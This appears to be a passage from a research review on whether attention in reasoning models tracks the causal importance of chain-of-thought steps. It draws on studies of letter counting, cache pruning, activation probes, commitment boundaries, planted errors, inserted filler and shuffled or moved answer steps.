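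*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) compared attention to evidence with the use of that evidence in a letter-counting task. A model sees a series of letters, one per conversational turn, and has to decide which of two target letters appeared more often. The main condition had 40 letters, split about 22 to 18, with no distractors. The ideal strategy is to weight every letter equally, regardless of its position.

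To measure how much each position counted, Xue and colleagues fitted a regression to the model's final preference for one letter over the other:

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀

Each x is +1 if the letter at that position is the first target letter and −1 if it is the second, and w is the position's weight in the decision. These weights include effects by every route, because they are calculated from the model's inputs and outputs alone. The researchers chose the letters, so position and content aren't correlated as they are in a reasoning trace.

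Seven open-weight models were tested on identical histories, with and without thinking. Without thinking, the models relied heavily on the last few letters, slightly on the first and very little on the middle. With thinking, the weights were nearly equal across all positions, and the models gave the correct answer a higher probability.

In four of the models, Xue and colleagues found that thinking hardly changed the distribution of attention over the original letters. They measured attention from the final query, the token that produces the answer, in heads that respond selectively to the letters and were chosen on separate data. This attention went mostly to the first and last letters both with and without thinking. With thinking, the middle letters therefore received little of it, even though they affected the decision about as much as the others.

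The reasoning text shows how this could happen. In trials that Xue and colleagues examined closely, the model went back through the letters while thinking, wrote down intermediate counts and sometimes rechecked them. The final query then attended partly to these counts and the written conclusions. Information about the middle letters had reached the answer through the counts, so the final query did not need to attend to those letters directly.

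This account rests on selected trials, although Xue and colleagues say most of the others they inspected looked similar. A direct test of the account would be to change a written count from 22 to 17 and see whether the answer follows it. The attention shares are also normalised over the letters, so they show how the final query divided its attention among the letters but not how much attention the letters received in total.

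The result is about attention to the input, and attention to a reasoning trace may work differently. But a trace can contain the same kind of intermediate summary, so if answer tokens attend little to the middle of the trace, that is weak evidence that the middle doesn't matter.

The unchanged attention shows that attention can favour both ends of a sequence even when the model uses the whole sequence evenly. Xue and colleagues suggest that the peak at the first letter partly reflects the general tendency to attend to early tokens, which would fit the attention-sink explanation. The peak at the last letter is harder to explain by closeness to the answer alone, because in the thinking condition the whole reasoning text lies between the two.

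### Pruning steps by attention

Some researchers have used attention to decide which steps to remove. If the model still answers correctly, they conclude that the removed steps were redundant and that attention identified them.

Choi and colleagues prune the cache during generation, using attention from their inserted end-of-thinking token to score the steps and removing the lowest-scoring ones first. Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 57.9% to 63.4% in the distilled Qwen model and from 52.6% to 55.9% in the distilled Llama model.

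The gain for Qwen comes almost entirely from three small competition sets.

| Problem set | Full cache | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 87.0% | 87.2% |
| Minerva Math | 59.9% | 60.5% |
| GaoKao | 65.8% | 67.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 36.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 75.0% | 82.5% |

The two AIME sets have 30 problems each and the AMC set has 40, so the combined improvement is ten more problems solved. The method reduced the average cache length by only about 3%, and on two of the six sets the cache grew. Removing a step changes what the model writes next, and sometimes the model then wrote more.

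These results suggest that removing steps that receive little attention does little harm and may help, but they don't show that choosing steps by attention made the difference. Pruning can help for other reasons, such as breaking up a loop of repeated attempts or leaving fewer tokens in the softmax. Comparing pruned traces with unpruned ones can't separate these effects from the effect of which steps were removed.

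Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtFold*, use attention to make training data for shorter reasoning. They start with a trace that led to a correct answer and proceed as follows:

1. They cut the trace off at earlier and earlier points, looking for the shortest opening stretch from which the model still answers correctly.
2. They score each remaining step by its average attention from the answer tokens.
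3. They remove the lowest-scoring steps and make the model answer again. If the answer is right they remove more, and if it is wrong they remove fewer.
4. They train the model to prefer the shorter successful traces and to avoid both the redundant steps and the cuts that went too far.

After this training, the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model used 56% fewer tokens on average over five test sets, and its accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.4%. Ordinary reinforcement learning without pruning reached 66.3%. Two methods that reward shorter traces cut tokens by 51% and 53%, with accuracy close to that of the original model, so most of the saving is possible without identifying individual steps.

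*ThoughtFold* is an even weaker test of attention than the method of Choi and colleagues, because it checks the answer after every cut. If the attention scores ranked the steps at random, the search would still find some steps that the model didn't need, but it would have to stop sooner.

### What happens when the choice is random

A better test is to compare ranking by attention with no ranking. In *Random Attention*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) kept the whole prompt in the cache and randomly chose which trace entries to keep, separately in each head. They compared this with four methods that score tokens, using three Qwen3 models and Phi-4-reasoning on mathematics, science and programming problems. Most tests kept about a quarter of a typical trace.

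In the main results, which cover three of the models, random choice was significantly better in 31 of 60 comparisons and significantly worse in one. It roughly matched TriAttention, the strongest of the scoring methods, which predicts how much attention a token will receive.

Much of the difference between methods comes from how they treat the prompt. The table below gives MATH-500 accuracy for three rules, first when the prompt competes with the trace for cache space and then when the cache always keeps the prompt. SnapKV ranks tokens by the attention they receive from the most recent queries.

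| Model | Rule | Prompt not protected | Prompt protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | SnapKV | 70.3% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Most recent tokens | 24.6% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Random | 45.9% | 87.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | SnapKV | 84.4% | 88.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Most recent tokens | 66.5% | 88.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Random | 75.9% | 91.0% |

With a full cache, the two models scored 93.9% and 92.2%. When the prompt and the trace had to share limited cache space, choosing what to keep by attention worked far better than choosing at random, presumably because it kept more of the question. When the prompt was always kept, choosing by attention did slightly worse than random in both models. The attention ranking helped distinguish the question from the trace, but it did not help choose which parts of the trace to keep.

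Wang and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of redundancy. The model restates the results it is still using, and every head stores its own copy of each token. They tested the second kind by planting a fact and controlling how many heads kept it. The model almost never retrieved the fact when one head kept it and almost always did when several heads kept it.

If a layer has eight heads and each keeps a random quarter of its entries during eviction, a token survives in at least two heads about 63% of the time. If the model states a result in three places, at least one survives in two or more heads about 95% of the time. Repeated eviction lowers these figures for older text, but restating a result raises them again.

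Redundancy also limits what can be concluded about attention from the result. Suppose an answer depends on a value that appears five times in the trace, and a head attends strongly to one copy. Deleting that copy changes nothing because the head can use another, so attention could pick out exactly the right content and still give no advantage over random choice. SnapKV also relies on attention from tokens the model has already generated, so it can miss an intermediate result that becomes important only later. Wang and colleagues expect content-based scores to help with facts that appear only once, which they say are rare in reasoning traces.

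Successful pruning shows that a trace contains many dispensable steps, but it is much weaker evidence about how to find them. A fair test would remove the same number of high-attention, low-attention and random steps from finished traces, matching the steps for length and position and leaving the prompt unchanged. Attention would count as a measure of importance if removing high-attention steps changed the answer most often and removing low-attention steps changed it least often.

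### Reading importance from activations

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of steps that still led to the right answer. They used five reasoning models, three of them distilled from R1, and kept only correct traces for mathematics problems that the model usually got wrong without reasoning. They first removed steps that gave away the answer, then cut each trace to the shortest opening stretch that still led to it.

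They removed steps from this stretch one at a time, keeping a removal only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text was still reasonably probable for the model. They ordered the removals by gradients, by the judgement of another language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro), or at random. The figures below are for HARP, a set of competition problems, and a smaller share means that they could remove more with that ordering.

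| Model | Gradients | Gemini | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23.0% | 31.7% | 26.2% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 26.4% | 41.0% | 29.7% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 27.0% | 41.4% | 29.2% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 28.1% | 40.7% | 32.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 26.3% | 35.3% | 24.1% |

Ranking by gradients, which measure influence, beat random order in four of these five cases and in all five on MATH-500, but usually by only two to four percentage points. Here too, most of the benefit came from checking the answer after each removal, and a good ranking added a little.

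Nikankin and colleagues then trained probes, small networks that predict from a model's internal vectors whether a step is removable. The probes were right about 80% of the time or more on balanced sets, where guessing would give 50%. A step's vectors depend only on that step and earlier text, so the information about whether it is removable is present before the model has written anything that uses the step.

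The labels came partly from gradients, so the probes might have merely learned to predict gradients. When the researchers took the labels from random-order removal instead, accuracy was still between 75% and 83%. Simple features didn't explain the result either, since a step's relative position, its length and the number of figures in it all had low correlations with the probe's predictions. The low correlation with position means that a step's importance in this sense doesn't depend only on whether it is near the start or the end.

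When a model processed a step without the preceding text, accuracy dropped by 10 to 20 points. Gemini, given the question and the whole trace, was right at most 60% of the time. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that activations contain information about a step's importance that the text doesn't reveal. But probes on one model's activations also worked for traces written by another model, so a model can recover much of the signal from the text alone, even if Gemini couldn't report it when prompted.

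Du and colleagues were less successful at predicting importance. They fine-tuned language models to find consequential steps, but in correct answers the results were far below the limit set by noise in the labels. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of importance and very different proportions of important steps. For example, a detector might correctly classify 80% of important steps and 80% of unimportant ones. If half of all steps are important, 80% of the steps it flags will be important, but if only 2% are, that share falls to about 8%.

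Probes show that a model's vectors contain information about a step's importance, but not that the model uses it. This information could guide attention, since heads compute their queries and keys from the same vectors. Researchers could test this by checking whether, among steps at the same position in the trace, a probe's score for a step predicts how much attention later tokens give it. They could then alter the vectors to raise or lower the score and see whether attention changes accordingly.

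## Whether the opening and the end of a trace matter more than the middle

Attention could concentrate on the start and end of a trace because of a fixed positional bias or because the content there is more useful. Both explanations fit if the start and end have a larger causal effect than the middle, but usefulness is a poor explanation if the middle matters just as much.

The experiments on this question seem to contradict each other, largely because they treat the text after an altered step differently. In some, the model rewrites everything after the step, so the result is the step's total effect on the answer, including any effect through later steps. In others, researchers hold the later text fixed to measure only the step's direct effect.

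### Errors in the opening

The largest effects reported for the opening come from Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They tested two models, a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen and Qwen3-8B, on AIME problems. They took the conclusion of a correct response, deleted the sentences that stated the answer outright, and placed the rest at the start of a new trace. For the faulty version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in that text. The model then continued from the word "Alternatively".

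| Model | Accuracy after the correct version | Accuracy after the faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

The distilled model generated only about 1,000 tokens per question with either version, compared with about 8,000 for Qwen3-8B, so it probably adopted most of the solution it was given.

These drops are very large, but the planted text is a finished solution with a wrong result, which would normally come near the end of a real trace. Liao and colleagues also tested no other position, so the experiment shows that an early error can be very damaging but doesn't show whether it is more damaging than a later one. The planted hints in *Reasoning or Retrieval?* worked slightly better at the end of a trace than at the start.

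Liao and colleagues also studied openings that the models had written themselves. They defined the first step as everything before the first "Alternatively" and made the model answer straight after it. When this early answer was wrong, the accuracy of the complete trace was 40% lower on average, and the correctness of the two answers correlated at 0.60. Question difficulty must explain some of this, because an easy question makes both answers more likely to be right. The drop was still 43% for questions in the hardest third of the accuracy range and 33% for those in the easiest, but questions within each third also differ in difficulty.

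The definition of a step also matters here. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the first "Alternatively" may come late or never. The "first step" can then contain a complete attempt at the problem, which would also explain why they found its wording closer to the final conclusion than any later step's.

On a benchmark built from deliberately flawed first steps, the largest drop among eight reasoning models was 11.4%. This is far smaller than the 66 points that the distilled model lost when given a planted solution, and is probably a better guide to the effect of an ordinary bad start.

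### Errors at three positions

A fair comparison needs the same kind of error at several positions. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct chain-of-thought responses from Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-tuned model without special training for long reasoning, and altered one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. They then deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. Some alterations changed a number or an operation, while others inserted a false claim, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was correct.

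The model followed the error to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases when the error came at the first position tested, 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at the last position. This supports the view that earlier positions have a modestly larger total effect. But the task mattered far more than the position, with a rate of 3.9% on grade-school mathematics and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems.

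An early error also leaves more of the response to be written, so position and the number of remaining steps change together. Jia and Mu discuss this confound, and when they group the responses by remaining steps, the rate dips in the middle. That dip is the closest result in these studies to a pattern where early and late steps have more causal importance than middle ones. However, it is based on only three positions, none in the last quarter of the response, where a late peak would be expected.

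The distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model propagated errors less often overall, so the decline with position may be weaker in reasoning models, which check their work more.

### Where the answer settles

Cutting a trace short shows how much of it the model needs to produce its final answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces after every sentence, forced an answer each time and recorded the model's confidence in it. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B on mathematics, logic and science questions, and kept only traces where the reasoning clearly helped.

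Confidence usually rose in one jump. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence that produces the largest rise the commitment boundary. Every trace has a largest rise, so even a trace where confidence grew gradually would have a boundary under this definition, but a ratio of 4.6 suggests that most of these boundaries mark real jumps.

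The position of the boundary depends mainly on the model. In Gemma it often came after 13–23% of the trace, and in GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%. From then on, confidence in forced answers stayed high, even though the traces still contained hedging and rechecking. The boundary also varies between traces from the same model. On MATH-500, cutting every trace at the same fraction of its length lowered accuracy from 80% to as low as 57%. Stopping where a probe detected the boundary kept 98% of the full accuracy while saving 26% of the tokens.

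Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, found something similar in five other reasoning models. They looked for the earliest step at which the model, if forced to answer, gave the same answer it eventually reached. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step. For most of the models, half of the questions had reached that step by 40–60% of the way through the trace.

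After the first match, the model may still switch to another answer and later return. On a multiple-choice question, a forced guess can also match by luck. The 41–52% figure is therefore better read as an upper estimate of how much of the text comes after the model settles on its answer.

In these results, the decisive sentence comes in the first quarter of the trace for one model and around the middle for several others, rather than at the end. But a model may become able to state an answer well after that answer became likely. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) suggests that cutting the trace just before a jump in answer probability may still leave enough text for the model to derive the same answer, so the timing of a jump doesn't measure the step's causal importance.

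Du and colleagues let the model continue freely from each step instead of forcing an answer. In 61% of responses from Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, most continuations from every step, including the first, reached the correct answer, compared with 24% with thinking off. In these responses, no part of the trace turned a likely failure into a likely success.

They also found that in 59% of the thinking model's incorrect responses, the chance of ending with that wrong answer climbed gradually, and in 24% a single step accounted for at least half the climb. Scalena and colleagues found a single jump instead, but they used a different measure, and the two can easily differ on the same trace. Suppose a series of choices about method slowly raises the chance of a certain result from 0.3 to 0.9, and then one sentence finishes the calculation. Free continuation shows the slow rise, while a forced answer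 may show only the jump at the end.

### What the text after the boundary does

Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it doesn't affect the answer. This is partly hindsight, because anyone who knows the final answer can find the last point at which the model changed to it, and by definition the answer doesn't change after that. It is much harder to tell whether the answer has settled while the model is still generating the trace.

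Min and colleagues applied two common stopping rules to complete traces. One stops when a trial answer is very confident, and the other stops after three identical trial answers in a row. The trial answer was wrong in 44% of stops under the confidence rule and 64% under the agreement rule. In 42% and 55% of those failures, respectively, the full trace reached the correct answer. Roughly 19% of stops under the confidence rule and 35% under the agreement rule would therefore have lost a correct answer, estimated by multiplying the averages. The later part of a trace can thus matter when an early answer is wrong.

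Some wrong answers also depend heavily on what the model writes at the very end. In incorrect responses from Qwen3-1.7B, Du and colleagues found that the steps stating the final answer were most often consequential, with thinking on or off.

Scalena and colleagues tested the two sides of the boundary more directly by changing numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces for AIME problems. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed some of its numbers by up to 5. In the other, they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary. The table gives the share of traces that still led to the original answer.

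| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary, later text removed | Changes after the boundary, earlier text intact |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison favours the conclusion more than it should. In the right-hand column, the model can still find the correct numbers in the earlier text, while the left-hand column lacks any later sentence that restated them. If researchers corrupted the earlier text and left the later text clean, the model might well recover the answer from the restatements.

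The right-hand column also contains a result that doesn't fit well with calling the later text epiphenomenal. Changing half the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, even though the text that had first produced each answer was intact. The later text can therefore affect the answer, even though deleting it leaves the answer the same.

We would expect a restatement to behave this way. Suppose a model calculates a result 40% of the way through its trace and repeats it at 60%, 80% and 98%. An answer token can take the result from any of the four places, and the last is nearest and probably the most clearly worded. That copy may receive most of the attention even though the calculation at 40% determined the answer. Any tendency to copy the last number in the trace would strengthen the effect. Deleting the last copy would still change little, as in the pruning experiments. Nikankin and colleagues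 also found little change when they intervened on one step at a time, and they too attribute it to redundancy.

A peak of attention at the end of a trace is therefore compatible with the content view even if the step that determined the answer came much earlier. For the same reason, the peak isn't evidence that the final steps determined the answer.

### Chains in which each step depends on the last

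The clearest causal evidence for recency comes from very short chains. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models small arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". After seeing three worked examples, the models wrote their steps in a set order: A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6.

They used activation patching on Qwen2.5-7B, one equation and four layers at a time, to see whether the next value became the one from a problem with different numbers. Patching worked only in three places:

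- in the equation that the model was completing
- in the last equation that stated the necessary sum, such as B = 2 + 3 for the value of B
- in the last equation that gave the value of a relevant variable, such as B = 5 for the step A = 1 + 5

Patching the original problem had little effect, though some models outside the Qwen family depended weakly on the problem. Kudo and colleagues describe the result as a strong recency bias, with each step depending on the one before it and the final answer relying mostly on the latter part of the chain.

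The bias could equally reflect attention to relevant content, because the format of these problems nearly always puts the value a step needs in a recent equation. Separating the effects of content and position would require a chain in which the needed value comes early and irrelevant equations follow it.

Their method also limits the effect an early step can have. They held the text of the chain fixed and let the model generate only the token of interest, so an early change couldn't spread through later text. If a patch changes the model's internal value for B from 5 to 6, the chain still contains the written step "A = 1 + 5", and the model can read the 5 from there. The method therefore tests direct effects, and in a chain that keeps restating its results, the latest statement will nearly always have the largest direct effect.

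A similar pattern appears in models that reason without words. A continuous thought is an internal vector that the model feeds back to itself as its next input, in place of a written token. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer models from scratch to use a series of these thoughts to decide which of two points in a graph could be reached from a starting point. Their training method, Abstract Token Curriculum, gives the model harder problems and more thoughts in stages, and supervises only the final answer.

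When the model gave its answer, about 50% of the attention in the first layer went to the last thought and only 1.4% to all earlier ones. However, this model answers from the position of the last thought, so the 50% is that position's attention to itself. It is therefore weak evidence of how an answer token would divide its attention over an earlier trace. In a comparison model trained with another method, Coconut, the last thought received 39.6% and the earlier ones 17.0%.

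Gatmiry and colleagues then replaced up to the first eight thoughts with random noise. Accuracy stayed at about 99% if they restored the original last thought before the model answered, but collapsed if the model computed the last thought from the corrupted ones. Restoring any single thought was enough for the model to compute the later ones correctly. Each thought apparently contains everything needed to compute the next, so the model can answer from the last thought alone but needs the earlier ones to produce it.

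They also suggest why training might lead to this. They studied a simplified one-layer model that computes whether a string contains an odd or even number of a certain symbol, and proved that a single large training step can move 99% of the attention to the latest thought, with a probability of at least one in four. That thought already holds the result for the string so far, so it is the easiest to use. This fits the view that training rewards recency, although the proof assumes that earlier stages of training have already produced a perfect partial result.

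*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found a more complex pattern in two other continuous-chain designs, Coconut and CODI. Interventions on individual thoughts showed that different thoughts had different functions and that their influence often skipped over neighbouring ones. A written trace should allow even more skipping, since the model can still read every earlier sentence and no single token has to hold the whole state of the problem.

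### How an early step can matter without receiving attention

Distinguishing total from direct effects reconciles these findings. In the models that Gatmiry and colleagues trained, the first thought has a large total effect on the answer but almost no direct effect.

The large drops that Liao and colleagues found are also total effects, because the model wrote everything after the planted step. They show that the opening can shape the rest of the trace, but not that the answer or even the later steps attend to it directly. An error can pass from each step to the next while every token attends only to recent text. The importance of the opening is therefore weaker support for the content view than it first appears. Content explains the early half of the attention pattern only if later tokens attend to the opening for information missing from recent text, such as a plan or a condition.

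Jia and Mu found that early errors do more damage than late ones, which is some indirect evidence that models go back to earlier steps. Suppose each step used only the one before, and the model had a 10% chance of correcting an error at every step. An error five steps from the answer would survive 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and an error one step away 90% of the time, so late errors would do the most damage. The finding makes sense if the model can recover from a late error by using correct results that it wrote earlier. But the model could also return to the question, so the finding doesn't establish that it reads the opening of the response.

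An outcome can also be nearly certain before the model has worked anything out. The models Kudo and colleagues tested solved their problems almost every time, but before the written steps began, a probe could read the value of A from Qwen2.5-7B's vectors only 17.9% of the time. The steps in such a chain are necessary but have almost no advantage. The same may be true of the steps in the responses that Du and colleagues found to be on course from the first step.

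### The missing curve of importance by position

None of these studies gives a full curve of causal importance against position for long reasoning traces. Jia and Mu have only three points, from shorter responses, which show a downward trend. Scalena and colleagues and Min and colleagues follow whole traces, but their curves show when a forced answer becomes available. For most of the models, much of the change in availability happens around the middle. Bogdan and colleagues plot the average importance of five kinds of sentence against each kind's average position, so their plot can't separate the effect of position from that of sentence type.

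The evidence therefore gives no good reason to assume that importance is U-shaped. If anything, total effects seem larger at the opening and direct effects seem larger at the latest statement of a result, while the sentence that makes an answer available is often in neither place. A content-driven head in GPT-OSS-20B that selected that sentence would attend to the middle of the trace.

Averaging could make even a complete curve misleading, as it does with attention. If the decisive sentence were equally likely to fall in any tenth of a trace, the average curve would be flat even though a single sentence settled each answer. Pooling a model that usually settles on an answer after a fifth of its reasoning with one that settles after two-thirds would produce a curve with two peaks that matches neither model.

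## What happens when position changes and content does not

In an ordinary reasoning trace, position and content vary together. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) divides traces from three models into 50 equal intervals and tries to predict what kind of step a passage is from its interval alone. Position was especially informative for extraction steps and final answers. The models' internal vectors predicted every kind of step better than position did, so position and content don't overlap completely.

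To separate position from content, researchers have to move a passage, or change its distance from the answer, without changing its wording. The experiments closest to this have all changed something else too.

### Adding filler before the answer

Lei and colleagues had Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B-it each write traces for 60 AIME problems, and used a much larger Qwen model to pick out five to seven critical insights in each trace. They then increased the distance between an insight and the answer by inserting filler at sentence boundaries between the two. Each unit of filler was a line break followed by a space. The distance grew in steps of 10%, up to 40%, with ten random placements of the filler at each step. At 40%, an insight 8,000 tokens before the answer would end up 11,200 tokens away.

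At the longest distance, the score before softmax had fallen by 19.2% in Qwen3-8B and 3.3% in Gemma. Both declines were steady and statistically significant. How much attention the insight lost depends on the original score. Relative to a token whose score stays the same, a 19.2% fall divides the insight's weight by about 2.6 if its score was 5, but only by about 1.2 if its score was 1.

RoPE could produce such a decline, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The insight comes before the filler, so its keys stay the same. The answer token's query changes because RoPE rotates it further and because the token now attends to a context full of blank lines. The second change could lower the score even in a model without positional encoding.

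Blank lines may also be a poor choice of neutral filler. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) compared several kinds of filler in supplied text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler. With inputs of 4,096 tokens, it scored 57.5% with neutral text as filler and 36.0% with whitespace.

Another way to add distance is to hide the filler from attention while still counting its positions, which leaves a gap in the numbering but adds no visible text. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that Llama-3 and Mistral models did worse with this hidden filler, by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens, and concludes that length itself hurts performance. But models don't encounter such long gaps in training. When Yinuo Liu had Qwen2.5-1.5B retrieve a four-digit code from about 32,000 tokens, accuracy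 fell 46 points with the filler hidden and hardly at all with the same filler visible, so the gap caused the drop, at least in that task.

Rival content reduced accuracy far more than distance did. When filler sentences had the same format as the one that gave the code, and some gave a different code for the same item, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more. Across five small models, the attention that selected heads gave to the correct sentence explained 35–58% of the variation in how much probability the right code lost, while length explained 2–8%. Attention was much less closely linked to causal effect in reasoning traces, where the rank correlation was 0.22. One likely reason is that the code appeared only once, whereas a reasoning trace often repeats its results.

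### Restating insights near the answer

If distance makes an insight harder to use, repeating the insight next to the answer should help. Lei and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on 60 AIME problems by changing the text between the tokens that open and close the trace and measuring the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

| Content of the trace | Average tokens | Probability of the correct answer |
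|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 16,731 | 0.512 |
| Original trace, then insights | 16,967 | 0.545 |
| Original trace, then question and insights | 17,109 | 0.557 |
| Insights alone | 236 | 0.387 |
| Random tokens, then insights | 16,967 | 0.127 |

Restating the insights raised the probability by only 0.033, and closeness may not be the cause, because the insights now appear twice. The extraction instructions were to list specific results in the order the model derived them, and they didn't exclude the final answer, so the last item on a list could be the answer. Placing the same list at the start of the trace would show how much of the gain comes from repetition.

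The last two rows of the table suggest that closeness isn't enough. In both, the insights come immediately before the answer, yet the probability is three times as high without the random tokens. Those tokens came from strings such as "xq" followed by a number, so they may have competed with the numbers in the insights. They also put nearly 17,000 tokens between the question and the answer.

Lei and colleagues built InsightReplay on the same idea. When a model finishes its trace, it lists its main conclusions, the list is added to the trace, and the model continues reasoning. Over six models and four benchmarks, three rounds of this raised average accuracy by 1.65 points, to 63.75%. The largest gain was 9.2 points, for the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a set of 62 programming problems. A control that only told the model to keep checking gained 0.61 points.

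Three rounds of replaying insights used 36% more tokens than ordinary reasoning, while the control, which continued checking instead, used 12% more. A single round is a closer match for the control in length. It used 14% more tokens than ordinary reasoning and gained 0.90 points, about 0.3 points more than the control gained.

The inserted text also includes the question, the current answer and an instruction to verify each conclusion. In one example, a small Gemma model had calculated 128 − 16 − 4 + 1 as 105. The replayed list repeated the mistake, and the model found the correct value, 109, only when it redid the sum. The improvement in this case came from checking, since reusing the nearby copy would have given the wrong answer.

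### Shuffling the sentences

Shuffling a trace changes the positions of its sentences but not their content. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, shuffled traces to study attention in Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B and the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they call DeepSeek-R1. They measured attention from the final-answer token to the whole trace, using 50 examples from each of five tasks.

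For each model and task, they subtract the attention "drop" on the shuffled trace from the drop on the real one. When the distilled model classified the sentiment of film reviews, for example, the drop was 26% on real traces and 7% on shuffled ones, a gap of 19 percentage points.

| Task | Distilled R1 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 19 | 11 | 3 |
| Science questions | 12 | 12 | 6 |
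| Commonsense questions | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| GSM8K | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Medical questions | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Basu and Chakraborty give a range of 7 to 19 points for the distilled model, which leaves out the medical questions. They also don't define the drop. It could be a decline from one layer to another or a comparison with some other baseline, so a positive gap doesn't necessarily mean the real trace received more attention.

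They shuffled whole sentences, so the words inside each sentence stayed in order and only those next to a sentence boundary got new neighbours. But shuffling breaks the links between sentences. For example, "So it must be 12" can now come before the sentence that explains what "it" is. Shuffling also changes the text that precedes each token, so the token's keys and values change along with its position.

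Basu and Chakraborty take a gap of at least 7 points as a sign that a model processes the content of its reasoning, and a smaller gap as a sign that it attends to position regardless of content. The second inference doesn't follow, because a shuffled trace has the same sentences as the original. A head that found the useful sentence wherever it stood would give the trace the same attention in both versions. Its gap would be zero, so they would classify its attention as positional. The gap measures sensitivity to sentence order, so it can't separate content processing from attention to position.

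The same traces could provide a better test if researchers followed each sentence to its new place and checked whether its attention moved with it or stayed at the old position. The published figures can't show this because they treat the trace as a single block.

The comparison between models is also hard to interpret. Qwen3-0.6B has the smallest gaps, but it is less than a tenth the size of the other two. Qwen3-8B's gaps are about as large as the distilled model's, so size may explain more than the difference in training.

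### Moving the answer in small models

A more direct test is to move the sentence that contains the answer. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Ming Liu (2026) did this on GSM8K with three instruction-tuned models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Liu gave each model an edited solution, added the marker that normally precedes the final number, and let the model fill in the number.

When the models wrote their own solutions, the final answer matched the last number in the reasoning 96–97% of the time, and more than 90% of the time when the answer was wrong. A solution normally ends with its result, so this match alone isn't evidence of a positional rule. To test for one, Liu placed the step containing the answer at five different points and shuffled the other steps around it.

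| Place of the answer step | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 61.4% | 66.7% | 58.8% |
| One quarter | 62.5% | 62.1% | 64.3% |
| Halfway | 64.9% | 66.7% | 68.3% |
| Three quarters | 68.5% | 76.7% | 69.1% |
| End | 99.2% | 96.3% | 58.0% |

The Gemma figures are unreliable because that model often failed to give the right number even when the number came last. In the other two models, accuracy changed little across positions in the first half of the solution and then jumped at the very end, with no sign of a U shape.

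Moving the answer away from the end also puts another number last, so what looks like extreme recency could be a preference for the last number. In another condition, Liu left the answer near the end and added text without numbers after it. Llama still gave the right answer 97.8% of the time, so for this model the answer had to be the last number, but other text could follow it. Qwen fell to 78.2%, which suggests that it was sensitive both to which number came last and to whether text followed it.

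Wording also affected how often the models copied a wrong number. When Liu added it in a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is", Qwen and Llama copied it 87–95% of the time. When the same number stood alone in the same place, Qwen copied it 45% of the time and Llama 26%. When it followed the word "Note", the rates were 21% and 34%. The models therefore relied on text that resembled an answer, and mostly used the latest one.

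A wrong final number could also override correct steps in the middle. Qwen answered 7.6% of the problems correctly when the intermediate steps were correct but the number at the end was wrong. When Liu cut the solution off before the answer first appeared, so that the model had to finish the calculation itself, it answered 39.9% correctly.

Liu also tested whether the heads that attended most to the answer were the ones responsible. In Llama, disabling the top five lowered accuracy from 99% to 79%, while disabling random sets of five had no effect. In Qwen, disabling the top five made no difference, and it took 17 heads to bring accuracy down to about half. High attention was therefore a much clearer sign of causal importance in Llama than in Qwen.

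Liu changed the position numbers in Qwen without changing the text. Stretching all distances by a factor of 2.5 caused no errors on 66 problems. Random gaps of 1 to 5 between neighbouring tokens lowered accuracy from 100% to 35.7%, a bigger loss than shuffling the steps caused. The average gap was 3, close to the harmless factor of 2.5, so the irregular spacing probably caused the loss rather than the added distance.

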